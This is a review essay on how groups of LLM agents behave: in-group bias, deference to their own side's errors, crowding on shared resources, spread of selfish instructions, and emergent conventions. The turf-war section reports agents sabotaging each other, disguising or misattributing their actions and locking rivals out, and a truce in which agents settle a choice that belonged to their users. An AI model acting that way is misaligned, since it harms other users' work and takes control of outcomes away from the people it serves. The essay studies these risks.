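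Chen's numbers depend on how the prompt is worded. Rewriting it in plain prose removed the history effect in some smaller models, and Chen makes the strong claim only for the nine stronger ones. Still, the result limits what we can conclude from the two voting games. Voters in those games lose nothing personally by how they vote, which resembles Chen's task where agents give up nothing, and labels might divide agents less when following one means giving something up.

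### Agents believe their own side's mistakes

A faction does more damage if its members also accept each other's errors. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. They varied whether these participants belonged to the model's group, which was defined by an arbitrary colour, by model family, or by being AI rather than human. In some trials, an eighth participant gave the correct answer.

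| Who gave the wrong answer | Who gave the right answer | How often models adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with no group | Nobody | 13.3% |
| Own group | Nobody | 16.7% |
| Own group | One outsider | 21.4% |
| Other group | Nobody | 7.6% |
| Other group | One member of own group | 5.2% |

The effect of one's own group is modest. In the human experiment that Soffer and colleagues adapted, the rate rose from 32% to 58%. But a correct answer from the other group made models more likely to follow their own group's error. Distrust of the other group looks useful in the table only because that group was always wrong there. The models weren't checking its answers any more carefully, so the same distrust could make them reject a correct one.

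The split between AI and human participants matters for people outside the group of agents. Models adopted a unanimous wrong answer 17.4% of the time when it came from other AIs and 11.8% when it came from humans. The rate for humans was not significantly below the 13.3% for participants with no group, so the gap looks more like extra deference to AIs than rejection of people.

*Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference among agents given personas, which are descriptions of a person to play. An agent first answered a question alone, then heard from one peer with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona. If both peers are wrong in different ways, the agent has no factual reason to prefer either.

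The "Tribe Coefficient" is the rate at which initially correct agents adopt the similar peer's wrong answer, minus the rate at which they adopt the dissimilar peer's. If those rates were 30% and 10%, the coefficient would be 0.2. It was positive for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, and it grew as the gap in similarity widened. Removing the persona descriptions while keeping the answers brought it close to zero. When one peer was right, agents' accuracy rose more if that peer was the similar one.

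Asking models to reason before answering may help. When Soffer and colleagues did this, the rate for participants with no group halved to 6.7%, and most of the group effects disappeared. But the agents in Del Giudice and colleagues' games often wrote thousands of characters of reasoning and still split, including on science questions. Reasoning seems to help more when agents use it to check an answer than to decide whom to support.

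### How one agent's bias can organise a whole population

In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) derive what happens when many agents learn from each other and some are biased. Each agent in their model has opinions on a set of yes-or-no issues and a level of trust in every other agent, and it updates both when it hears a statement.

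Let p be the probability that the statement is true, in the listener's view, and q the probability that the speaker is misleading. The listener expects to hear the statement if it is true and the speaker reliable, or if it is false and the speaker misleading. The probability of hearing it is therefore

Z = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a plan will fail and thinks there is a 20% chance that a colleague is misleading it. The colleague says that the plan will work. Then p = 0.1, q = 0.2 and Z = 0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the colleague's statement is misleading rises to 0.18/0.26, or 69%, and the agent's confidence that the plan will fail drops to 69% as well. The agent's trust in the colleague changes more than its view of the plan because it was less certain about the colleague to begin with.

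Caticha and colleagues add bias by shifting how much a listener seems to agree with a statement. They convert p to a score h, the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so p = 0.5 gives h = 0. A biased agent uses h + b if the speaker has the same label as the agent and h − b if not. In the example, h is −1.28. With b = 1, the same statement from a colleague with the same record becomes more likely to be misleading, rising from 20% to only 28% if the colleague shares the agent's label, but to 96% if not.

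The researchers simulated 100 such agents while varying the strength of the bias and the share of agents that had it. Four patterns appeared.

| Bias in the population | What forms |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Two camps that trust and agree among themselves, unrelated to the labels |
| Moderate bias towards own label in nearly all agents | Trust and opinions both divide along the labels |
| Strong bias towards own label in about half the agents | Trust divides along the labels, but opinions don't |
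| Widespread bias towards the other label | Agents distrust their own group, and no consistent camps form |

Testing one agent can therefore reveal its bias but not the state of the group, which also depends on how many other agents share that bias. The first row also bears on the fault-line argument, because agents with no bias still polarised, along a line that grew out of chance differences at the start. Del Giudice and colleagues would have missed camps like these in their unlabelled groups, because they compared those groups only with the true model families. But lasting camps can't have been common there, given how reliably the groups agreed on a leader.

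The simulated agents were equations, not LLMs. When Caticha and colleagues checked the learning rule on a language model, its opinions moved in the predicted direction in 95% of 550 measurements, and its trust did so in 86% of 712. These results support the rule for a single exchange, but they don't show that a population of LLM agents would settle into the same four patterns.

### Disposition or imitation?

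Models may show these biases because they copy how people write about their own and other groups. Savcisens (2025), in *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, considers the training data the likely source, and Lee agrees. Human text does contain this pattern. Tech Policy Press' *New research finds large language models exhibit social identity bias* describes an analysis of real chatbot conversations in which users' sentences about their own group were 86% more likely to be positive. Further training on partisan text made models about five times more hostile to outsiders, while chatbots trained with human feedback were less hostile than models trained without it.

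Models may also treat the experiment as something to act out, so a measured bias can partly reflect how they interpret the task. When Chen deleted a sentence telling agents they would receive nothing either way, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from more than half to a quarter. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B refused a minimal-group task in 14.4% of trials with no persona, but in none with an agreeable persona.

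Agents can also develop group biases without learning from human text. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that began with no knowledge and learned only from images and rewards. They developed biases based on colour because they came to associate familiar colours with reward. Enough good experiences with the other colour could undo the bias, though this took longer than acquiring it.

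A fixed disposition to favour one's own group fits the evidence worst. All 15 of Chen's OpenAI models favoured the other group as soon as their own group did, which agents with a fixed disposition would not do. Their behaviour looks more like a readiness to use whatever categories and habits they can see. That readiness may be hard to train away entirely. *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026) traced "us versus them" bias to particular connections inside four older models. Disabling those connections reduced the bias but also damaged the models' general language ability.

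A group that can't agree on a leader has failed whether its agents are loyal or merely copying loyalty, but the remedy depends on which it is. A fixed disposition would call for different models, while a response to visible cues can change when the cues do.

### What hiding labels costs

Del Giudice and colleagues propose showing agents only what they need for the task, such as what each peer can do. An orchestrator, the software that routes work between agents, would keep the names of models and providers, so an engineer could still trace a bad answer to the model that produced it. Keeping this information matters because detecting the kind of bias that Lee found requires knowing which group each agent belongs to.

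Hiding group labels late may not end favouritism. When Chen hid them after ten rounds, agents that remembered who belonged to which group still showed favouritism. This disappeared on 14 of 15 models when the candidates were also given new names. But new names also erase individual reputations, so other agents can't tell who cheated earlier. People using the commons Ostrom studied could punish overuse because they knew who was responsible.

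A compromise is to give agents lasting individual names and never reveal their groups. The unlabelled agents in the two voting games each kept the same number throughout, and they didn't split by family. But those games lasted 30 rounds at most. Over a longer period, agents might work out the families from writing style or tell each other.

Labels can also carry information that agents should use. Ten agents that run on one model may share a blind spot, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten different models. If agents can't see which model family the others belong to, they can't account for this, and the orchestrator has to do it.

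Hiding identity therefore shifts some power back to a central party that holds the list of who is who, and the agents and their owners have to trust it. A company that runs all its own agents already has such a party. Where agents belong to many owners and nobody is in charge, someone would first have to create one. Even then, an owner who wants its agents to recognise each other could still put a label in their messages.

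## What happens when agents compete and nobody is in charge?

Agents that compete for something scarce often crowd into the same option and leave capacity unused elsewhere, even when none of them is hostile. Agents whose instructions conflict may even sabotage each other's work. Neither problem could appear in the voting games with labelled agents, because all the agents won or lost together.

### Seven small models and one limited resource

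*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies devices that must decide for themselves whether to use a scarce resource, such as a charging point or a wireless channel. In each round, seven agents either try to use the resource or hold back. The system overloads if more than C of them try, and Johnson varied C from 1 to 6.

The agents run on six language models (one model appears twice) that are tiny by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model receives a string of digits, the numbers of agents that tried in recent rounds, and gives a probability for each possible next digit, without reasoning about the game. Code outside the model adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C. The sum, p_LLM, is the model's estimate of the chance that demand will fit within capacity.

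Agents differ in what they do with this forecast. An agent's disposition p runs from 1, for a follower, to 0, for an anti-follower that does the opposite. The probability that the agent tries to use the resource is

p_eff = p · p_LLM + (1 − p)(1 − p_LLM).

If the model predicts an 80% chance that demand will fit, a follower tries with probability 0.8 and an anti-follower with probability 0.2. An agent with p = 0.5 tries half the time whatever the forecast.

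An agent scores +1 if it tries to use the system and demand stays within capacity, or if it holds back and the system overloads. Otherwise it scores −1. Johnson compares five levels of sophistication.

| Level | How agents decide | Do they adjust p from experience? | Do they form tribes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent coin flips with probability C/7 | No | No |
| 2 | Identical models | Yes | No |
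| 3 | Different models, all followers | No | No |
| 4 | Different models | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different models | Yes | Yes |

At level 5, each agent's loyalty to its tribe depends on how well the tribe does. An agent whose loyalty drops too low moves to the tribe that best matches its disposition. Within about 50 rounds, the seven agents usually sorted themselves into three followers, three anti-followers and one loner.

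The best level depended on how scarce the resource was. With C below 4, the coin flips of level 1 caused the fewest overloads and level 2 caused the most. With C at 4 or more, levels 4 and 5 did best. The ranking changed where C was about half the number of agents, and this was also true with 11 and 15 agents.

### Factions can reduce overload or add to it

Johnson explains the effect of tribes with a sum of squares. Agents in a bloc push demand up or down together, so their contribution to the variance of demand grows with the square of the bloc's size. Tribes of three, three and one give 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, while seven agents moving together give 7² = 49. Splitting a herd into tribes therefore limits how much demand can swing. At C = 2, letting agents form tribes cut the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points compared with level 4.

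The effect reversed when capacity was ample. Average demand at level 5 stayed around three or four agents when the resource could serve five or six, and overloads were somewhat more common than at level 4. In the runs with 15 agents and capacity for two-thirds of them, tribes raised the overload rate by 8.9 points.

A simplified version shows why the effect changes sign. Suppose each bloc tosses one fair coin, and all its members try if the coin lands heads. The table gives the share of rounds in which the system overloads.

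| How the seven agents move | Sum of squares | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 | C = 4 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | 7 | 94% | 77% | 50% | 23% | 6% |
| Blocs of three, three and one | 19 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| One bloc of seven | 49 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Average demand is 3.5 in every row, but blocs make it vary more in both directions. As a result, demand happens to fit in more rounds if capacity is below the average, and is too high in more rounds if capacity is above it. The sum of squares measures the size of these swings, not how often the system overloads. At C = 2, the bloc of seven overloads the system less often than the three smaller blocs do, but exceeds capacity by five agents each time it does.

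The choices of Johnson's tribes are correlated. The followers tend to try when the anti-followers hold back, so demand is often three or four. That exceeds a capacity of two but fits within a capacity of four, which is why the crossover comes at the capacity where a tribe first fits.

At C = 1, followers in the tribal version won 84.2% of rounds, although the system overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson reads this as individuals profiting from collective failure. But demand stayed within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so followers rarely got the resource. At least about nine in ten of their wins came from correctly staying away during an overload.

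Johnson also advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give all the cars the same cheap software, and a city with five stations to pay for diverse models that learn. But the comparison favours the cheap option because the coin at level 1 has a probability of exactly C/7. With a single station, seven such coins would cause an overload in only 26% of rounds. Someone has to know the number of cars and stations to set the coin, which requires a little central planning even if nobody directs the cars afterwards.

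The study's main limit is that Johnson built the tribes in. A loyalty rule, coded outside the models, sorts agents by disposition, and Johnson chose the starting dispositions. The abstract describes the tribes as forming "spontaneously", but Johnson acknowledges that whether devices would develop such groups by themselves is an open question. The study therefore shows only what tribes do to a shared resource once they exist. The voting games, in which agents split along visible labels, are better evidence that agents form tribes unprompted.

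### Larger models also ask for too much

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), commercial models played a similar game in groups of three or four. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players, saw attendance in recent rounds, and gave a reason for each choice. With four agents and two places, groups of larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and groups of smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a fair coin, the system would have been overloaded in 31.25% of rounds.

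The gap between large and small models may not be due to size. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their 43 runs also varied the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness. Personality prompts alone made a large difference. When three agents competed for one place, groups told to be cautious overloaded it in 25% of rounds, and groups told to be optimistic did so in 89%.

The "tribes" in this study are three statistical types of individual behaviour, not factions. "Opportunistic" agents, for instance, asked for the resource in about 85% of rounds, while "conservative" ones asked in 20%, and their longest runs without it averaged 73.5 rounds. The agents didn't know who the others were and had no way to favour anyone.

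Mori and Johnson suggest that similar models overload a system because they reason alike and so act in step. Let N agents each try with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' choices. The variance of demand is then

N · p(1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 100 agents and p = 0.5, independent choices give a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 agents. A correlation of 0.1 between the agents' choices multiplies the variance by 10.9 and raises the standard deviation to 16.5. A system with room for 60 agents would rarely overload if the choices were independent, but would often overload with this correlation.

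This mechanism is real, but it doesn't explain the worst results in the study. Within the groups that shared a personality, the agents' choices were nearly uncorrelated, and the agents mostly asked too often. If three agents each ask 80% of the time, independently of one another, they will overload a single place in about 90% of rounds.

### Good information can send everyone to the same place

Current models act alike when they receive the same information. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave each agent one job to finish on either of two simulated servers before a deadline. Server A had failed and then recovered, but the outdated official status report still listed it as down.

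In the key test, nine agents had one round left. Server A could take six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish at most eight jobs. The agents couldn't see each other's choices, but they all saw a record showing that A had just completed a job, along with a description of how A could recover. The researchers ran 24 groups on each of five models.

Groups running on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every request to server A and finished about six jobs. Groups running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used both servers but sent 147 of 216 requests to server B, the smaller one, and finished 4.9 jobs on average. If every agent had picked A with a probability of about 0.74 and B otherwise, the groups would have finished 7.4 jobs on average.

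The crowding didn't even serve the agents' own interests. An agent that joined eight others at A had a six in nine chance of finishing its job, but it would have been certain to finish at B. The agents didn't know how many others were left, but telling them didn't solve the problem. Haiku agents still all chose A, and Luna agents spread out more with one layout of the status report but less with another.

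A small difference between agents helped more. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what it was for.

| Numbers in each group | Jobs finished, GPT-6.1 Sol | Jobs finished, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| The same number for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| A different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

The second and third conditions used the same set of prompts, distributed differently among the groups. The overall share of agents choosing A barely changed, but the distribution affected whether the agents in a group all made the same choice. Distinct numbers made little or no difference to Haiku and Luna, so this isn't a general solution. The result still complicates the argument about fault lines, because a visible difference can divide agents who need to agree but can also help agents who need to make different choices.

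How much crowding costs depends on the circumstances, as in Johnson's model. Suppose n jobs remain, the servers can take a and b jobs per round, and there are h rounds left. If everyone uses A, the number of jobs lost unnecessarily is

min{n, h(a + b)} − min{n, ha}.

With nine jobs, capacities of six and two, and one round, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. With only six jobs, or with a second round, the loss is zero, and in the experiments it disappeared in both cases. Agents that all do the same thing may therefore seem to work well together until the system gets busy.

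### Crowding can last even when agents see its cost

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested whether agents spread out once they have experienced crowding themselves. Each day, 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 Mini chose between two identical roads, and each agent saw its own travel times from the past five days. A road's travel time in minutes was 20 + 80 × (the share of agents on it), so an even split meant 60 minutes for everyone.

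When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, average travel time was 64 minutes. The researchers then added one sentence warning that many drivers would probably see the message and switch to that road. Average travel time rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents used the same road. They avoided the nearly empty road because they expected others to take it.

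At a typical split of 47 to 3 between the two roads, an agent on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes and could have cut this to 26.4 by switching. Few did, and the pattern persisted after 100 rounds. Without any message, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, so the jam moved back and forth and trips were just as slow.

The warning pushed agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini in the same direction, but they didn't all settle on one road. Groups of 20 people given the same warning stayed close to an even split. Varied responses helped agents too. When only five of 20 agents received the warning and the rest saw the previous day's travel times, the average travel time was 65 minutes, compared with 71 when none received it.

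When agents coordinate badly and crowd together, the people they act for can suffer more than outsiders do. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80.

### Free requests can swamp a shared system

Software agents competing for a resource can request it many times a second. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

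Each agent had a reason to ask more often, since a slot might open at any moment and another request took almost no effort. Unlike the buyers in Hayek's tin market, they faced no price to discourage them. Anthropic reports figures for only one run, so they illustrate how bad such a contest can get but not how often it happens. As a remedy, it suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on protocols, though it adds that this depends on their instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

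In a similar case outside the laboratory, programs competing to collect training data for language models have already knocked small code-hosting websites offline, as Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. The operators of those sites had no part in the competition.

### Success can spread selfish instructions

Competition also affects which instructions people give their agents. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users whose assistants played games in which each player gains by being selfish, but everyone loses if all players are selfish. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies in words, following either a selfish or a collective instruction, and then turned them into code. Because the code played the games, the groups could be far larger than most experiments with live models allow.

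After each set of games, every user looked at another user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying was 50% if both had done equally well and rose to at most 73% if the other had done better. The table shows the group's total earnings after 2,000 generations of games and copying, on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Why selfishness pays | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
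|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Contributions double and everyone gets an equal share, including those who gave nothing | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | Everyone benefits if at least half contribute, and those who don't contribute save the cost | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | Taking more pays now, but the resource regrows only if enough players hold back | 91% | 15% |

In the groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with the selfish instruction. Size matters partly because, in the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back 2/4 of a unit in a group of four but only 2/64 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing nearly doubles. Willis and colleagues also point out that a small group may happen to consist entirely of cooperative assistants, which then do so well that other users copy them. This almost never happens in a large group.

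The decline came from users sensibly copying whatever worked for others, not from a faction or hostile agent. The choice of model also mattered. When every assistant in a public goods group had a selfish strategy, Gemini's strategies still earned a good total, while GPT's earned almost the minimum. But Gemini did badly in the common pool game, where even 64 assistants with collective instructions reached only about 50%.

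The simulation leaves out much that might prevent the decline. The assistants couldn't talk, recognise each other or build a reputation, and their strategies never changed once written. Real users also sometimes stay with a product out of habit instead of copying whoever earns most. Willis and colleagues present the results as indications of risk, not predictions. Ostrom's irrigators could talk and punish overuse. Experiments that add such rules to groups of agents test whether the same remedies work for software.

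### Agents with contradictory instructions fight

In all these cases, the agents could in principle have shared, but Anthropic's "turf war" experiment made sharing impossible. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to convert one program, running on a shared machine, into a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use, with 120 four-hour runs per model.

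With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, using more aggressive methods as the runs went on. Some disguised their actions or made them look like another agent's. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended.

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out of the shared machine |
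| Passivity | All but one of the agents gave up and refused to escalate |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a solution |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Agents that made peace usually did so because they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They often apologised in writing, removed their harmful code and asked a human to step in.

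The three agents fought because their goals differed. They all ran on the same model, so the fight didn't follow differences in model family or in any label they carried. Each act of sabotage then made the fight worse because it seemed to confirm that the others were hostile. This fits the idea that a decentralised group splits along an existing difference, but the experiment was designed to include a difference that no agent could ignore, so it doesn't show how often such conflicting goals occur in practice.

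In the turf war, the newer models usually ended the conflict, which the older ones often failed to do. But agents running on Mythos 5 and an earlier version, Mythos Preview, sometimes locked their rivals out before reversing the lockout and making peace. On a real system, even a brief lockout could do damage. These results only partly support Hammond and colleagues, who expected conflict to get worse as agents become more capable. Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out a task and willingness to get along with others are separate qualities, and that more skilled agents can use force sooner.

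A coordinator might have prevented the fight by noticing that the three tasks were incompatible, but Anthropic didn't test this. In a separate experiment, it compared ways of organising swarms of agents that spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Some swarms were only told to form teams, some had prescribed roles, and some had one agent as chief executive handing out the work. The type of organisation made little difference, and all the games were bad.

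The model mattered more than the structure there as well. Agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but left most of their changes unmerged, often because the changes clashed. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged more by mostly staying out of each other's files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 merged at a high rate while doing real work on shared files. So naming a leader doesn't guarantee order, at least when the leader is another agent of the same kind and the rest share a goal. A coordinator that could cancel one of three contradictory tasks would be a different case.

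### A truce can leave out the users

Agents can settle a conflict peacefully and still fail the people they work for. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a tournament that the best-performing version of the program would win. The agent using the language Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but were likely to favour its own version. When it won, the losers gracefully gave up the task their users had set them.

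This may still have been better than four hours of sabotage. At most one of the three users could get what they had asked for, and an agent that kept trying would have harmed the other two. But the agents made a decision that belonged to the users, who might have had reasons for their choice of language that a speed test couldn't measure, such as which language their staff could maintain. Price collusion among sellers' agents is a related problem.

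The agents avoid this if their truce is to stop work and ask a human to decide. Anthropic's 98% figure includes both kinds of truce, so it measures how often the agents stopped fighting by agreement, not how often the users kept control of the outcome.

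## Do agents left to themselves converge, and is convergence harmless?

Groups of AI agents often settle on the same choice without anyone telling them to. Whether this does harm depends on what they agree on. Agreeing on a file name is harmless, since any name works as long as everyone uses it. But five reviewers who all overlook the same flaw are no better than one, and when sellers' agents agree on a high price, customers pay more.

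### The naming game

Researchers study spontaneous agreement with the naming game, in which a population has to agree on one name for an object although its members talk only in pairs. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a simple version. Each agent keeps a list of names, which starts empty. On each turn, a speaker and a hearer are chosen at random.

1. The speaker says a random name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
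2. If the hearer also has that name, both agents delete all their other names.
3. If the hearer doesn't have it, the hearer adds it to its list.

Here is a short game with four agents.

| Turn | Who speaks to whom | Name | Lists of agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | bap (new) | bap / bap / empty / empty |
| 2 | 3 to 4 | kol (new) | bap / bap / kol / kol |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | bap | bap / bap / kol, bap / kol |
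| 4 | 3 to 1 | bap | bap / bap / bap / kol |
| 5 | 1 to 4 | bap | bap / bap / bap / kol, bap |
| 6 | 4 to 2 | bap | bap / bap / bap / bap |

If agent 3 had said "kol" on turn 4, agent 1 would have added that name, and "kol" could still have won.

Large populations go through the same stages. In a population of 2,000, the agents first invent about 1,000 names. The names spread, and the agents' lists grow until many of them overlap. Successful turns, which delete names, then become common, and one name quite suddenly replaces the rest. The number of turns needed to agree grows roughly as the population size to the power 1.5, so a population twice as large needs about 2.8 times as many. If the agents stand in a line and can talk only to their neighbours, doubling the population multiplies the number of turns by eight.

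### Language models form conventions too

The agents in Baronchelli's model follow fixed rules. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, replaced them with LLMs. The main experiment used 24 agents running on the same LLM. In each interaction, two agents paired at random each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a population, so the agents had no reason to aim for group-wide agreement.

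The agents still settled on a shared letter with all four models. They did so by round 15 with three of the models and took longer with Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models whose agents showed no preference at the start. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues tracked Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M. With an empty memory, the agents picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third interaction, they picked it 56.3% of the time.

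The bias came from how agents reacted to their history. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q went back to Q only 45% of the time, though the two rates would have been equal if agents treated the letters the same. Later partners therefore met M more often, which made M more likely to succeed. Testing single agents with no history would not have revealed this bias.

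Once a group had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the other one. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% with Llama 3 to 67% with Llama 2. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. The letter a model favoured was harder to dislodge than the other one. Some Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on the other letter switched to the favoured one without any committed agents.

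### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may simply be reproducing the results of similar experiments described in their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models and asked whether the set-up resembled any known theory. Most models identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

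In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models believed they were playing against a single partner. Sticking to the first successful letter makes sense with one partner, but it would hinder agreement in a population, because different pairs succeed with different letters. A memorised script also would not explain why a few committed agents can overturn a convention or why a group abandons one on its own.

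The reply is convincing about which letter wins, since no textbook contains the claim that Llama 3.1 should prefer M. The objection is stronger against using LLMs as stand-ins for people, because an agent trained on descriptions of human behaviour is not independent evidence of it. Why agents converge matters less to anyone deploying them, since they still converge even if they learned to do so from text about convergence.

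### Group size can create or reverse a bias

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran the naming game with 11 pairs of socially loaded words, such as "her" and "his". They first measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible history, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. This made very large groups practical to simulate. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to Quadir, a communications officer at City St George's, University of London.

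Interaction sometimes magnified the agents' initial preferences, sometimes produced a preference in a group whose members had started out neutral, and could also reverse a preference. For example, when choosing between "straight" and "gay", individual Llama agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The table shows how often groups running on GPT-4o settled on "African" when the alternative was "White". Individual agents were neutral between the two.

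| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Large groups are more predictable because luck averages out. Suppose each member of a group has a 55% chance of voting for one word. That word wins a majority in 57% of groups of three, 84% of groups of 101 and 99.9% of groups of 1,001. Chance plays a similar role in the naming game, although it isn't a vote. In a small group, a few lucky early matches can decide the outcome, so the result tends to reflect the agents' first preferences. In a large group, the way agents respond to their accumulated history matters more. If those responses favour the other word, the preference reverses.

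The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Although individual preferences were nearly identical, groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his". Large Llama groups could remain mixed instead of converging when choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

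Flint and colleagues call these results "collective misalignment", by which they mean that the group's choice differs from its members' preferences, not that it departs from human values. The words had no context, and choosing one over another had no consequences. Drift of this kind would matter more if it led agents that screen job applications to favour one kind of candidate. The experiment didn't test that, but it does show that a test on ten agents may not predict what a thousand will do.

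### A thousand agents and a meaningless choice

In August 2026, news outlets reported that 1,000 AI agents had agreed on a meaningless choice without being told to (for example, Öz (2026), *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*). The study first appeared as a preprint, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, and *Science Advances* published it in 2026 under a slightly different title.

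Each agent started with one of two arbitrary opinions. One at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's current opinions and chose again. They had no memory and earned nothing by agreeing. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

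where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, the "majority force", measures how strongly agents follow the majority. The same formula describes how atoms line up in a magnet.

Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, so m = 0.2. If β is 3, the next agent has a 77% chance of choosing that opinion, so the majority tends to grow. If β is 0.5, the chance is 55%, and the majority tends to shrink. The tipping point is β = 1.

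Full agreement takes more than that, because an agent strays with a probability of about e^(−2β) even when everyone else agrees. In a group of N agents, the expected number of straying agents falls below one only if the majority force β is greater than about ½ ln N, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but on most models the force weakened as the group grew. The limit on group size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest group in the study.

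This seems to contradict Flint and colleagues, whose larger groups became more certain of the outcome, but agents in the naming game see only their own last five interactions, whatever the group size. Here, an agent in a group of 1,000 has to take in a list of 999 opinions.

In a group above the size limit, the study's formula predicts that agents keep changing their minds rather than form lasting camps. AlphaGalileo's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, says instead that such groups split into two factions that each stick to their decision. In one run, 150 agents on Llama 3 70B did break up into ever smaller groups, but the researchers' procedure separated them by opinion whenever a group failed to agree in time, so the splits are not evidence of factions.

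The agents knew only what the others had chosen, so they had little basis for a choice besides the majority. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place" but don't show agents working together on complex tasks.

### Agreement can hold against the agents' own leanings

Following the majority costs nothing when the options are equally good. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues tested what happens when agents have a preference. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to positions on immigration, and added a bias h to the formula:

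P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

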